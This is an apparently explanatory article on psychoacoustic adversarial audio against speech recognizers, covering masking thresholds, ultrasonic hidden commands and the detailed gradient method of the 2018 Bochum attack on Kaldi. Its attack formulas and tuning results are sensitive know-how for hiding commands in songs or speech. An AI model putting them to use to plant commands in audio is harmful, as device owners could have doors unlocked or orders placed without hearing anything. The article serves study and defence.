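# Psychoacoustic adversarial examples against automatic speech recognition

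## Speech recognizers and inputs made to fool them

A psychoacoustic adversarial example is a sound recording that an attacker has altered so that a speech recognizer outputs words of the attacker's choosing, with the alteration fitted to a model of human hearing so that listeners hardly notice it. Speech recognizers, also called automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, turn recorded speech into text. Psychoacoustics is the study of how people perceive sound, and MP3 compression uses it to discard the parts of a recording that listeners would not miss. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls et al., 2018), from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, used the same knowledge to decide where to add sound in attacks on Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for building speech recognizers. Other groups have since tried the idea on different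 recognizers and through loudspeakers in real rooms, and have looked for defences. Phones, smart speakers and cars act on what they transcribe, so a hidden command could place an order or open a door while the owner hears only a song.

### From sound to text

Speech recognizers typically work with 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, so the sentence "unlock the front door", spoken in two seconds, arrives as a list of 32,000 numbers. A hybrid recognizer such as Kaldi processes this list in stages, using a neural network to score speech sounds and a separate search to find the words.

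It starts by cutting the list into short overlapping frames. A frame of 20 milliseconds holds 320 numbers, and if a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds the sentence gives about 200 frames. After multiplying each frame by a fixed window, the recognizer applies a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites the frame as a sum of pure tones:

X(t, k) = Σₙ x(t, n) · w(n) · e^(−i2πkn/N)

Here t is the frame, k the tone, n the position within the frame, w the window and N the number of samples in a frame. With 320 samples, the tones are 50 Hz apart and go up to 8,000 Hz. Each X(t, k) has a strength and a phase. The recognizer discards the phase, which speech recognition doesn't require, and keeps the logarithm of the squared strength, log |X(t, k)|². These values form an image of the sentence, with time on one axis, frequency on the other and log energy as the brightness.

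A neural network then gives each frame a probability for every possible speech sound, or for finer units that depend on the neighbouring sounds. For the example sentence, this makes a table of about 200 rows and, in a large system, thousands of columns. A search finds the words by combining this table with a pronunciation dictionary and a language model (probabilities for sequences of words). It looks for the most likely path through a hidden Markov model, a chain of states in which each state stands for part of a speech sound and can repeat for as long as the sound lasts. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) traced the word "Echo" through Kaldi and found that its first vowel came out as one instance of one state, then seven of another.

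The same words spoken fast or slowly give different tables, but the search maps all of them to the same text, so an attacker needs to produce only one of many possible tables. Yuan and colleagues also note that people typically need six or more frames to make out a speech sound, while most recognizers need only three or four. An attacker can therefore fit a command into less time than a listener would need to follow it.

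An end-to-end recognizer uses one neural network to map audio directly to text. DeepSpeech, the system Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, computes features for 50 frames per second and, for each frame, gives a probability for every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. To turn a string of these symbols into text, the recognizer merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With the blank written as "–", the string "d d o – o o r" becomes "door", but without the blank it would become "dor". The network learns letters and their timing together from recordings and transcripts, with no separate stage for speech sounds.

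### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. In audio, the attacker starts from a harmless recording x, the carrier, and adds a second sound δ, the perturbation:

x′ = x + δ

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong transcription. This is a weak goal for speech because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, getting "test sentence" transcribed as "test sentense" is of little use. A targeted attack has to produce one particular text. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recording of "Play the Beatles" that the recognizer transcribes as "Unlock the front door". Nearly all the work discussed below concerns targeted attacks.

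Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including every learned parameter, while a black-box attacker can only submit recordings and read the outputs. Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that keeping a model secret offers little protection, because an attacker can query a closed system, train an imitation of it, run a white-box attack on the imitation and hope that the resulting audio also fools the original.

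White-box access helps so much because it gives the attacker gradients. Training a neural network means measuring the error of its output with a loss function, computing how the loss would change with each parameter, and shifting all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and does this to the input. The loss L now measures how far the output is from the one that leads to the target text, and the chain rule carries its derivative back through the network, the logarithm, the squared strength and the Fourier transform to each of the 32,000 numbers in the recording. The update is

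xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − α · ∂L/∂xᵢ

where α is a small step size. After some hundreds or thousands of rounds the recognizer outputs the target text, and δ is the sum of all the small changes. One big step does not seem to be enough. Carlini and Wagner tried a standard single-step method from image attacks and found that the loss fell at first and then levelled off well short of the target phrase.

This procedure doesn't limit how loud δ can get, so attackers add a penalty or a cap. Carlini and Wagner minimized |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), where ℓ is the loss for target text t and c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation quiet and making the attack succeed. They also capped the peak of δ and kept lowering the cap until they could no longer find a solution.

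### Counting errors and measuring added sound

Word error rate (WER) is the number of word deletions, insertions and substitutions that separate an output from a reference text, divided by the number of words in the reference. In attack studies the reference is the target text, so the attacker wants a low WER. If the target is "unlock the front door" and the recognizer outputs "unlock front doors now", one word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra, so the WER is 3/4, or 75%. WER can exceed 100%. If the attack fails and the recognizer transcribes the carrier, "play the Beatles in the living room and the kitchen", only one "the" matches. That leaves three substitutions and six insertions against a four-word reference, for a WER of 225%. *Imperio* (2019), a study of attacks through loudspeakers, counts an attack as successful only at a WER of 0%, which is the sensible standard for a command.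 An average WER does not show how many attacks reached 0%.

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the ratio of the carrier's power to the perturbation's power, expressed in decibels: 10 · log₁₀(P_carrier / P_perturbation). A carrier with 25 times the power of the perturbation has an SNR of about 14 dB, and one with equal power has an SNR of 0 dB.

A single ratio for a whole recording doesn't show where the noise is. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNRseg) is the average of the decibel ratios of the individual frames. If a recording has two frames, a loud vowel with energy 1,000 and a pause with energy 1, and the perturbation has energy 1 in each, the frame values are 30 dB and 0 dB, so the SNRseg is 15 dB. The ordinary SNR is 10 · log₁₀(1,001/2), or about 27 dB, even though the noise is as strong as the signal in the pause. For both measures, a higher number means less added noise.

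### Hidden commands before the hearing model

The first well-known attacks distorted the command itself instead of hiding it in a carrier. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) tried to make commands that a device would obey and a person would take for noise. Their black-box version rebuilt a spoken command from only the acoustic features that recognizers use, adjusting the settings until Google's recognizer still accepted the result but a human tester could no longer follow it. Across three commands, phones recognized 60% of the distorted versions and 85% of the normal ones, while online workers understood 41% and 81%. Results varied widely by command. For "OK Google", human understanding fell to 22% with no drop in phone recognition, but workers understood the distorted "call 911" 94% of the time, more often than the normal recording.

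The white-box version worked much better. It targeted CMU Sphinx, an older open-source recognizer with no neural network. Sphinx recognized the command in 82 of 100 playbacks from a loudspeaker half a metre away, in a room with almost no background noise. Human judges counted only 1 of 377 transcriptions by workers as correct. Making that one command took 32 hours. A person in the room would still hear a burst of noise and might well wonder about it.

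One way around this is to leave the range of human hearing altogether. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, took a recorded command m(t) and used it to vary the strength of a tone at a frequency f above 20 kHz, which people cannot hear:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

Microphones are slightly nonlinear and turn the ultrasonic signal s into roughly A·s + B·s². The squared term contains (B/2)(1 + 2m + m²), where m is the voice command. This part lies in the audible range, so it passes the filter that removes ultrasound, and the command reappears inside the device. A perfectly linear microphone would produce only ultrasound, which the filter would remove. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices with seven recognizers. The greatest working distance was 175 centimetres, on an iPhone 4s. On an iPhone 6 Plus they could trigger the assistant only from 2 centimetres and could not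 get a command recognized at all. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), which uses the same principle, reports 100% success against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that had an average success rate of 76% on five voice assistants at 8.85 metres, using equipment that fits in a carry bag. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that sends ultrasound through a tabletop from a transmitter fixed underneath. It woke the assistants on six smartphones with median success rates above 89.8%.

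Surveys often discuss ultrasonic attacks alongside adversarial examples, but ultrasonic attacks exploit the microphone rather than the neural network. The recognizer receives something close to an ordinary spoken command and transcribes it correctly, so retraining the network to resist misleading inputs would not stop the attack, but using a microphone that suppresses ultrasound would. The attacker also needs a suitable transmitter near the device. An adversarial example in the audible range exploits what the network has learned and can be stored in an ordinary audio file.

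Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech was of this second sort and used gradient descent. They picked ten wrong target phrases for each of 100 recordings, and the attack succeeded every time. They measured loudness by comparing the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the carrier. The mean was −31 dB, which puts the perturbation's peak at about one thirty-fifth of the carrier's, and 95% of the values were between −15 and −45 dB. A refined loss function lowered the mean to −38 dB, but it worked reliably only when the recognizer used the simplest way of choosing its text. Classical music could also serve as the carrier, with a louder perturbation at −20 dB. These results are for files fed directly into the recognizer. None of the examples survived being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

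Yuan and colleagues hid commands in songs and designed the attack from the start to work when played through loudspeakers. They tested 12 commands and 26 songs against Kaldi. When the audio was fed in directly, Kaldi decoded every command, at SNRs between 14 and 18.6 dB. For playback, they added random noise during the optimization to make the attack tolerate differences between loudspeakers, and recorded the songs with an iPhone 1.5 metres away. The success rate, measured as the share of words decoded correctly rather than of whole commands, ranged from 60% to 96% depending on the loudspeaker and the command.

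In the *CommanderSong* listening survey, none of the 204 participants could make out a word of any command, but some noticed something abnormal in the songs. The survey therefore doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that the songs can control a device "without being noticed". Depending on the genre, between 15% and 28% of participants noticed something abnormal in the songs made for direct input, and an average of 65% did in the playback versions. The higher figure is unsurprising because the playback versions had an SNR below 2 dB, and at 1.7 dB the perturbation has about two thirds of the power of the music. Many listeners blamed the loudspeaker or the radio for what they heard, which may be good enough for an attacker.

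### Why a small change can still be heard

More surprisingly, people also heard Carlini and Wagner's much quieter perturbations. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used that attack on Lingvo, another end-to-end recognizer, and played the results to online listeners wearing headphones. Asked whether a single recording contained any background noise, 66% said yes for the adversarial examples and 19% for clean speech. Listeners judged an adversarial example identical to its original 24% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same clean file.

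The problem is the limit on δ, which comes from research on images. Image attackers cap the largest change to any pixel, and a small enough cap gives a picture that looks the same as the original. For sound, as Qin and colleagues explain, the cap leads to a little noise spread evenly through the whole recording, while speech is uneven. Suppose the perturbation peaks 31 dB below the loudest moment of a sentence. In a pause between two words, where the room's hum might be 50 dB below that moment, the perturbation is 19 dB above the hum, or about nine times its amplitude. Speech is also uneven in frequency, so a faint hiss at 6,000 Hz is easy to hear during a vowel whose energy is mostly in the low range.

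SNR does not measure whether people can hear the added noise, and Schönherr and colleagues rejected it for this reason. SNRseg handles pauses better but, as *Imperio* notes, it still counts all added sound, audible or not. Whether a listener hears noise of a given strength depends on what else is sounding, because a loud sound hides fainter ones close to it in pitch and time. To keep δ inaudible, an attacker has to know how much noise the carrier will hide at each moment and frequency.

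## How one sound can hide another

To measure how much one sound hides another, hearing researchers play a faint test sound alongside the first and raise the test sound's level until the listener notices it. That level is called the threshold, though detection becomes more likely gradually as the level rises. The handbook chapter *Psychoacoustics* therefore defines the threshold by probability, for instance as the level at which a listener picks the right one of two options 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This means people sometimes hear sounds just below the threshold.

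### Silence, neighbouring frequencies and neighbouring moments

The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which people can hear a tone when nothing else is sounding. Researchers give it in decibels of sound pressure level (dB SPL), a scale whose zero lies close to the faintest audible sound. Qin and colleagues approximate it with a standard formula, in which F is the frequency in kilohertz:

T_quiet(F) = 3.64 · F^(−0.8) − 6.5 · e^(−0.6(F − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · F⁴

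The threshold of hearing in quiet is about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3.4 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB at 3,300 Hz and 51 dB at 15,000 Hz. The dip around 3,300 Hz comes mainly from the ear canal and outer ear, which resonate there and boost the sound at the eardrum by up to 15 dB. A low hum may therefore go unheard at a level where a hiss near 3,300 Hz is hard to hide.

In frequency masking, a louder sound, the masker, raises the hearing threshold at frequencies near its own. This happens because each place along the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue in the inner ear, responds to a limited range of frequencies, so the ear works like a row of overlapping filters. A listener trying to hear a faint tone relies on a filter centred near the tone's frequency, and only the part of the masker that passes through this filter interferes.

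How much a sound can hide depends on whether it is noise-like or tonal. According to *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding*, a tutorial review, a noise-like masker can hide a tone that is only about 6 dB weaker, but a tone can hide noise only if the noise is about 20 dB weaker. Masking also reaches further upwards in frequency than downwards. Measured thresholds fall by 55 to 240 dB per octave below the masker, and less steeply above it. The upper slope gets shallower as the masker gets louder, so a loud low note can hide sounds well above its pitch.

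Temporal masking is the effect of a masker on sounds that come before or after it. Forward masking, which affects sounds after the masker, fades to nothing within 100 to 200 milliseconds however strong it was at first. Making the masker 10 dB louder may raise the hearing threshold after it by only 3 dB. Backward masking, which affects sounds before the masker, is much weaker. *Time Masking*, a page from the measurement equipment maker NI, puts its reach at about 20 milliseconds, and *Psychoacoustics* notes that practised listeners often show little or none. An attacker can therefore hide some noise just after a vowel, but little in the middle of a half-second pause.

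### The Bark scale

The ear's filters get wider as frequency rises, so the distance in hertz between two sounds is a poor guide to whether one masks the other. Hearing researchers instead use critical bands, which are the frequency ranges within which the ear pools sound. In 1961, Eberhard Zwicker tabulated 24 adjacent bands covering 0 to 15,500 Hz. The bands are about 100 Hz wide below 500 Hz, and the highest is 3,500 Hz wide (Völk, 2015, *Updated analytical expressions for critical bandwidth and critical-band rate*). One band is one Bark, and a frequency's position on the Bark scale is roughly the number of bands below it.

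Zwicker and Terhardt (1980), in *Analytical expressions for critical band rate and critical bandwidth*, replaced the table with an equation that computers could use, accurate to within 0.2 Bark:

b(f) = 13 · arctan(0.76 f / 1,000) + 3.5 · arctan((f / 7,500)²)

With f in hertz, this formula puts 500 Hz at 4.7 Bark, 1,000 Hz at 8.5 and 8,000 Hz at 21.3. Audio sampled 16,000 times per second only contains frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, so it covers about 21 of the 24 bands. The scale is convenient because a masker's curve has roughly the same shape anywhere on the scale, so one formula can describe the curve for both a hum and a whistle.

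### What MP3 does with masking

A compact disc stores every sample as a 16-bit number, or 705,600 bits per second for one channel. An MP3 encoder saves most of those bits by storing the sound less exactly where people won't notice. It converts short stretches of sound into frequency components and rounds their values, which adds noise. Each bit saved doubles the rounding error, making the noise 6 dB stronger. The encoder estimates a masking threshold for each frequency band and moment, then aims to round just coarsely enough that the noise stays below it. It can also drop components that lie wholly below the threshold. Painter and Spanias (2000), in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, cite estimates that about 2 bits per sample are enough for most music to sound the same as the original, and report that several coders come close with 1.

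The MPEG-1 standard, which includes MP3, describes two hearing models. Model 1 sorts the components of the sound into tones and noise by looking for peaks in the spectrum. Model 2, which is meant for MP3, checks how well the previous stretch of sound predicts each component, because steady tones are more predictable than noise. Both models then spread the masking to neighbouring bands and account for the threshold in quiet.

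Schönherr and colleagues took the thresholds for their attack from the MP3 model. Eisenhofer and colleagues' defence uses MPEG-1 thresholds to delete inaudible sound before it reaches the recognizer's neural network.

### Computing the threshold

The appendix to Qin and colleagues' paper gives every formula for a calculation that follows the outline of model 1. It begins with a short-time Fourier transform, the frame-by-frame transform that recognizers also use, but with longer frames of N = 2,048 samples, a new one starting every 512. At 16,000 samples per second, a frame lasts 128 milliseconds and its frequencies lie 7.8 Hz apart. If S(k) is the value at frequency step k, the power in decibels and its normalised version are

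P(k) = 10 · log₁₀ |S(k) / N|²

P̄(k) = 96 − max P + P(k)

The second line shifts the whole scale so that the loudest component is at 96 dB. An audio file doesn't store sound pressures, so the calculation must assume how loud the recording will be when played. The perturbation's power gets the same shift as the carrier's, so the two are directly comparable.

The next step is to find the maskers. A component is a masker if it is at least as strong as its immediate neighbours on either side, reaches the threshold in quiet, and is not exceeded by any other component within half a Bark. Its power is then added to that of its two immediate neighbours to give the masker's level, P̄ₘ. Model 1 separates tones from noise at this point, but Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone. Tones hide less than noise does, so this keeps the threshold conservative.

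Each masker then gets its own curve. For a masker at position b(i) and another frequency at b(j), with Δb = b(j) − b(i), the individual threshold is

T(i, j) = P̄ₘ(i) − 6.025 − 0.275 · b(i) + SF(i, j)

The two middle terms set how far the threshold lies below the masker at the masker's own frequency. SF is the spreading function, which consists of two straight slopes:

SF = 27 · Δb, for frequencies at or below the masker

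SF = (−27 + 0.37 · max(P̄ₘ(i) − 40, 0)) · Δb, for frequencies above it

Below the masker's frequency, the threshold drops by 27 dB per Bark, whatever the masker's level. Above it, the threshold drops by 27 dB per Bark for maskers up to 40 dB and more gradually for louder ones, which reproduces the upward spread of masking found in listening tests.

Finally, the calculation adds all the individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet into one global masking threshold θ:

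θ(j) = 10 · log₁₀ (10^(T_quiet(j)/10) + Σᵢ 10^(T(i, j)/10))

Masking thresholds add as powers, so two maskers that each give 30 dB at some frequency together give 33 dB there, not 60. For a whole recording, the result is a grid with one threshold for each frame and frequency step. The model predicts that the carrier will hide the perturbation wherever the perturbation stays below the threshold.

### A 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz

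Take one masker, a tone at 1,000 Hz with P̄ₘ = 60 dB, and leave out everything else in the frame. Its position is

b = 13 · arctan(0.76) + 3.5 · arctan(0.0178) = 8.51 Bark

so the threshold lies 6.025 + 0.275 · 8.51 = 8.4 dB below the tone. At 1,000 Hz itself, where SF is zero, it comes to 60 − 8.4 = 51.6 dB.

One Bark below the tone, at about 851 Hz, SF is −27 dB and the threshold is 51.6 − 27 = 24.6 dB. One Bark above the tone is about 1,166 Hz. The tone is 20 dB above the 40 dB mark, so the upper slope is −27 + 0.37 · 20 = −19.6 dB per Bark, and the threshold is 51.6 − 19.6 = 32.0 dB. Adding the threshold in quiet, which is between 2.8 and 4.0 dB at these frequencies, raises the 24.6 dB threshold to 24.7 dB and leaves the others unchanged.

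In terms of octaves, the lower slope works out at about 116 dB per octave, which is inside the range of 55 to 240 from listening tests. The same calculation for a quieter and a louder tone shows how the curve changes:

| Tone at 1,000 Hz | Threshold at 851 Hz | Threshold at 1,000 Hz | Threshold at 1,166 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 7.3 dB | 31.6 dB | 6.8 dB |
| 60 dB | 24.7 dB | 51.6 dB | 32.0 dB |
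| 80 dB | 44.6 dB | 71.6 dB | 59.4 dB |

Raising the tone from 60 to 80 dB increases the masking threshold by 20 dB at and below the tone's frequency, and by more than 27 dB above it. An attacker can therefore hide a much stronger perturbation in the loud parts of a carrier, especially at frequencies just above a strong component.

### Where the model can be wrong

The 51.6 dB threshold at the tone's frequency is probably too high. It allows an added sound to be only 8.4 dB weaker than the tone, but the tutorial's figure for noise under a tone is about 20 dB, which would put the threshold near 40 dB. A perturbation made of many small changes is more like noise than like a tone, and vowels contain many tone-like components. The calculation also treats each 7.8 Hz step separately, while the ear pools sound over a whole critical band, which here is about 160 Hz, or 20 steps. Noise just under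 the threshold in all those steps adds up to several decibels more than a single tone at the limit. Treating every masker as a tone therefore does not make the threshold safe in every case.

Errors in the masking formula matter less for audio coding than for an attack. Coder designers tend to be cautious, and the tutorial describes one simplified model that starts by keeping the noise 29 dB below the signal in every band. Rounding noise is also undirected, whereas gradient descent pushes the perturbation in a particular direction and has extra room to do so wherever the formula overestimates masking.

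Another weakness of Qin and colleagues' calculation is that it covers only frequency masking, not masking over time. A 128-millisecond frame can contain both the end of a pause and the start of a loud vowel, but it gets one threshold, set mostly by the vowel. Backward masking covers only about the last 20 milliseconds of the pause, so noise added earlier in the pause can be audible. Audio engineers call this fault pre-echo, a smear of noise just before a sudden sound such as a drum hit. To prevent it, coders limit how fast the threshold may rise from one frame to the next. The overlapping frames in Qin and colleagues' method give some of the same protection, since a frame that ends before the vowel has its own low threshold.

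The model also describes a typical listener. *Psychoacoustics* treats a person's threshold in quiet as normal if it is within 20 dB of the average at any one frequency. Adults also lose sensitivity to high frequencies as they age. Painter and Spanias describe the formula for the threshold in quiet as representing a young listener with acute hearing, so most people should hear less well than it predicts, though a few will hear better. These differences should matter most in pauses, where there is no masker and the threshold in quiet determines what people hear.

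Whether the noise stays hidden also depends on the playback volume, which coder designers can't know in advance. Painter and Spanias explain that designers commonly assume the smallest value the file can hold plays at close to 0 dB SPL. Setting the loudest component at 96 dB follows similar reasoning, because 16-bit numbers span about 96 dB, but most people listen to speech at a much lower level. Suppose the real level is 20 dB lower than the assumed one. The tone in the example then reaches the ear at 40 dB, and noise that sat exactly at the threshold at 1,166 Hz arrives at 12.0 dB, about 5 dB above the new threshold of 6.8 dB shown in the table. At 851 Hz the same change helps the attacker, since the noise falls to 4.7 dB, below the new threshold of 7.3 dB. Turning the volume up can also expose the attack, because noise in the pauses can rise above the threshold in quiet.

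All of this assumes that the recording reaches the ear unchanged, which is nearly true of good headphones but not of a phone's loudspeaker across a room. The tutorial points out that small loudspeakers reproduce some frequencies much more strongly than others and add distortion. If a loudspeaker weakens 1,000 Hz by 10 dB but leaves 1,166 Hz alone, the tone arrives at 50 dB and its threshold at 1,166 Hz drops to 18.3 dB, while the noise there stays at 32.0 dB, nearly 14 dB too loud. Reflections from walls can cause similar changes, which differ from one seat to the next. Masking also weakens when the noise and the masker seem to come from different directions, because two ears can partly separate them. A perturbation played from a loudspeaker on a shelf would therefore be easier to notice when masked by a person talking at the table than by music from the same loudspeaker. Other noise in the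 room helps the attacker, because a fan or passing traffic raises the threshold for other sounds and can cover a perturbation that somebody with headphones would hear.

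## The 2018 Bochum attack on the Kaldi recognizer

Schönherr and colleagues built the masking threshold into the gradient descent, so that each iteration changes the recording most where the original audio should mask the change. They posted their paper in 2018 and presented it at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2019. The attack is white-box, and the attacker feeds the altered file directly to Kaldi, without a loudspeaker or microphone.

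The team trained Kaldi with its standard recipe for the Wall Street Journal corpus, which holds more than 80 hours of people reading newspaper sentences aloud, mostly without background noise. The dictionary has over 100,000 words, so an attacker can choose almost any English sentence as the target text. In one example, a speaker reads a sentence about a union's offer for United Airlines, and Kaldi outputs "deactivate security camera and unlock front door". Because the training set is narrow, the results may not carry over to a recognizer trained on noisier and more varied speech.

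### Fitting the command to the carrier

Many tables of speech-sound probabilities lead to the target text, and gradient descent needs one of them as its goal. The simplest choice is to divide the carrier evenly among the command's states, so a command of 60 states in a carrier of 600 frames gets 10 frames per state. But this ignores what the carrier sounds like, and may assign a vowel to a frame that contains a hiss.

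Forced alignment gives the attack a better target. As *Imperio* explains, developers normally use it in training, when they have a recording and its transcript but don't know which frame belongs to which sound. The transcript fixes the sequence of states, and the search chooses how many frames each state lasts to find the most probable timing given the network's outputs. The Bochum team used the same tool, which comes with Kaldi, but gave it the carrier with the command as its transcript. This produced the timing at which the carrier already comes closest to the command. In the sentence about the union, for instance, the hiss at the start of "said" might serve as the first sound of "security".

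The alignment runs once, before the first round, and produces a target table y′ that lists the unit the network should output for each frame. For some pairs of carrier and command, forced alignment finds no solution, and the attack uses the even division instead.

### Carrying the gradient back to the sound wave

The loss compares the network's table y with the target table y′, using cross-entropy:

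L(y, y′) = −Σ y′ · log y

The sum runs over all frames and units. The paper prints y and y′ the other way round, but this is the usual form. If the network gives the target unit a probability of 0.5 in a frame, that frame adds 0.69 to the loss, while a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9.

Kaldi normally computes its features before the neural network starts, so a gradient taken through the network alone would stop at the features. An attacker could alter the features and then try to rebuild a sound from them, but the recognizer has thrown away the phase, so many different sounds fit the same features. The Bochum team avoided this by rewriting the feature extraction as extra layers at the front of the network. Kaldi's accuracy stays the same, and the chain rule now reaches the recording itself:

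∇x = ∂L/∂F(χ) · ∂F(χ)/∂F_P(x) · ∂F_P(x)/∂x

Here F_P is the feature extraction, χ = F_P(x) are the features, and F is the original network. The last factor is the product of four simple derivatives:

| Step | What it computes | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Window | x_w(t, n) = x(t, n) · w(n) | w(n) |
| Fourier transform | X(t, k) = Σₙ x_w(t, n) · e^(−i2πkn/N) | e^(−i2πkn/N) |
| Squared strength | \|X\|² = Re(X)² + Im(X)² | 2 · Re(X) and 2 · Im(X) |
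| Logarithm | χ = log \|X\|² | 1 / \|X\|² |

The squared magnitude of a complex number has no single derivative with respect to that number, so the attack treats the real and imaginary parts as separate inputs.

The product of the last two derivatives is at most 2/|X|. This bound is 0.02 for a component of strength 100 and 2 for a component of strength 1. Other things being equal, plain gradient descent therefore makes the largest changes to the quietest parts of a recording, where the carrier masks the least, so some correction for hearing is more important than it would be if the changes were spread evenly.

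### Scaling the gradient by the room that is left

The correction starts from a table H of masking thresholds, one for each frame t and frequency k. The attack computes H once from the unaltered carrier and reuses it in every round. The calculation uses the hearing model of MP3, which works on stretches of 576 samples, or 36 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. These are much shorter than the 128-millisecond frames in Qin and colleagues' calculation, so a pause before a vowel is less likely to get the vowel's high threshold.

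In each round, the attack measures how strong the perturbation has become. If S is the spectrum of the carrier and M the spectrum of the altered recording, the perturbation's level in decibels is

D(t, k) = 20 · log₁₀ (|S(t, k) − M(t, k)| / max |S|)

Subtracting this level from the threshold gives the room that is left, R, which is negative where the perturbation is already too loud. The attack then adds the tolerance λ and sets every value that is still negative to zero:

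R(t, k) = H(t, k) − D(t, k)

R\*(t, k) = max(R(t, k) + λ, 0)

It rescales R\* to run from 0 to 1 over the whole recording, does the same with H, and multiplies the gradient by both results:

R̂ = (R\* − min R\*) / (max R\* − min R\*)

∇X\*(t, k) = ∇X(t, k) · R̂(t, k) · Ĥ(t, k)

The team added the factor Ĥ after finding that R̂ alone did not keep the noise down where the carrier tolerates only very small changes. Ĥ steers the changes towards frames and frequencies with a high threshold, which are the loud parts of the carrier.

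Suppose a recording had only three points, and λ is 20 dB:

| Threshold H | Perturbation D | Room R | R\* with λ = 20 | R̂ | Ĥ | Share of gradient kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | 50 dB | 10 dB | 30 dB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 dB | 35 dB | −5 dB | 15 dB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 20 dB | 45 dB | −25 dB | 0 dB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the middle point the perturbation is 5 dB over the threshold, but it can still grow at an eighth of the normal rate. With λ = 0, only the first point would still change. The rescaling subtracts the minimum, so adding the same tolerance λ everywhere matters only if it keeps some points from being set to zero. Once no points are set to zero, raising λ further has no effect.

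A share of zero stops the attack from directly changing a point, but it doesn't remove noise that is already there. Changes aimed at neighbouring points can still affect it, because every sample of the recording belongs to more than one overlapping frame and contributes to all frequencies. A perturbation can therefore exceed the threshold even with λ = 0.

### What the thresholds cost and what alignment recovers

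To see what each step contributes, the team ran the attack on 70 sentences read by ten speakers, with 500 rounds of gradient descent for each sentence. Without hearing thresholds and with the command spread evenly over the carrier, the word error rate against the target text was 1.43%, the same rate that would result if one attack in 70 got every word wrong and the rest got none wrong.

The noise was plainly audible, however. The paper measures it with φ, but the printed formulas for φ contradict each other. φ is meant to be the average number of decibels by which the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold, taken over all frames and frequencies, with points below the threshold counted as zero. The paper computes it from the positive values of H − D, but these occur where the perturbation is below the threshold. Read literally, φ would therefore be highest for the quietest perturbations.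 The results show the opposite, so the intended meaning is clear, and a lower φ means less audible noise. Because points below the threshold count as zero, the points above it exceed it by more than φ on average.

For the plain attack, φ was 11.62 dB. Adding the thresholds with λ = 20 dB reduced φ to 7.04 dB but raised the WER to 64.29%. Forced alignment lowered the WER to 36.43% and φ to 5.49 dB, because a command that starts out closer to the carrier needs smaller changes. Alignment also helped at the other tolerances except λ = 0, where the WER was very high with or without it.

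The full attack still does much worse than the plain one at this setting. A fairly small number of complete failures could explain the 36%, since a failed attack on speech can score well over 100%.

### Speech and music at different tolerances

The team next varied the tolerance and the number of rounds, using a single target text for all carriers. The paper gives 72 speech clips and 70 music clips here, but it gives 70 speech clips for the earlier test and 72 pieces of music for a later one, and the percentages fit that order better. These are the WERs against the target text:

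| Tolerance λ | Speech, 500 rounds | Speech, 1,000 rounds | Music, 500 rounds | Music, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 1.79% | 1.04% | 1.22% |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 3.93% | 8.16% | 10.07% |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 5.00% | 13.89% | 9.55% |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 7.50% | 22.74% | 15.10% |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 22.32% | 31.77% | 31.60% |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 76.96% | 60.07% | 56.42% |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 128.93% | 77.08% | 77.60% |

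The noise measure φ, in decibels, moves the other way:

| Tolerance λ | Speech, 500 rounds | Speech, 1,000 rounds | Music, 500 rounds | Music, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 10.11 | 10.80 | 4.92 | 5.03 |
| 50 dB | 6.67 | 7.42 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| 40 dB | 6.53 | 7.54 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| 30 dB | 5.88 | 6.85 | 3.53 | 3.40 |
| 20 dB | 5.49 | 6.46 | 3.39 | 3.49 |
| 10 dB | 4.70 | 5.72 | 2.98 | 3.20 |
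| 0 dB | 3.05 | 3.61 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

An attacker can lower the WER on speech by running more rounds or raising the tolerance λ, and raising λ lowers it more while adding less noise. At λ = 20 dB, doubling the rounds from 500 to 1,000 lowers the WER to 22.32% and raises φ to 6.46 dB. Keeping 500 rounds and raising λ to 30 dB lowers the WER to 16.43% and raises φ to 5.88 dB. Each round adds a little noise, so a strict threshold with many rounds can end up noisier than a looser one with few. The paper therefore advises against going beyond 500 rounds.

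Even a tolerance λ of 50 dB, which blocks hardly any changes, gives a much lower φ than using no thresholds. This is probably because the factor Ĥ, which does not depend on λ, still steers the noise into the loud parts of the carrier.

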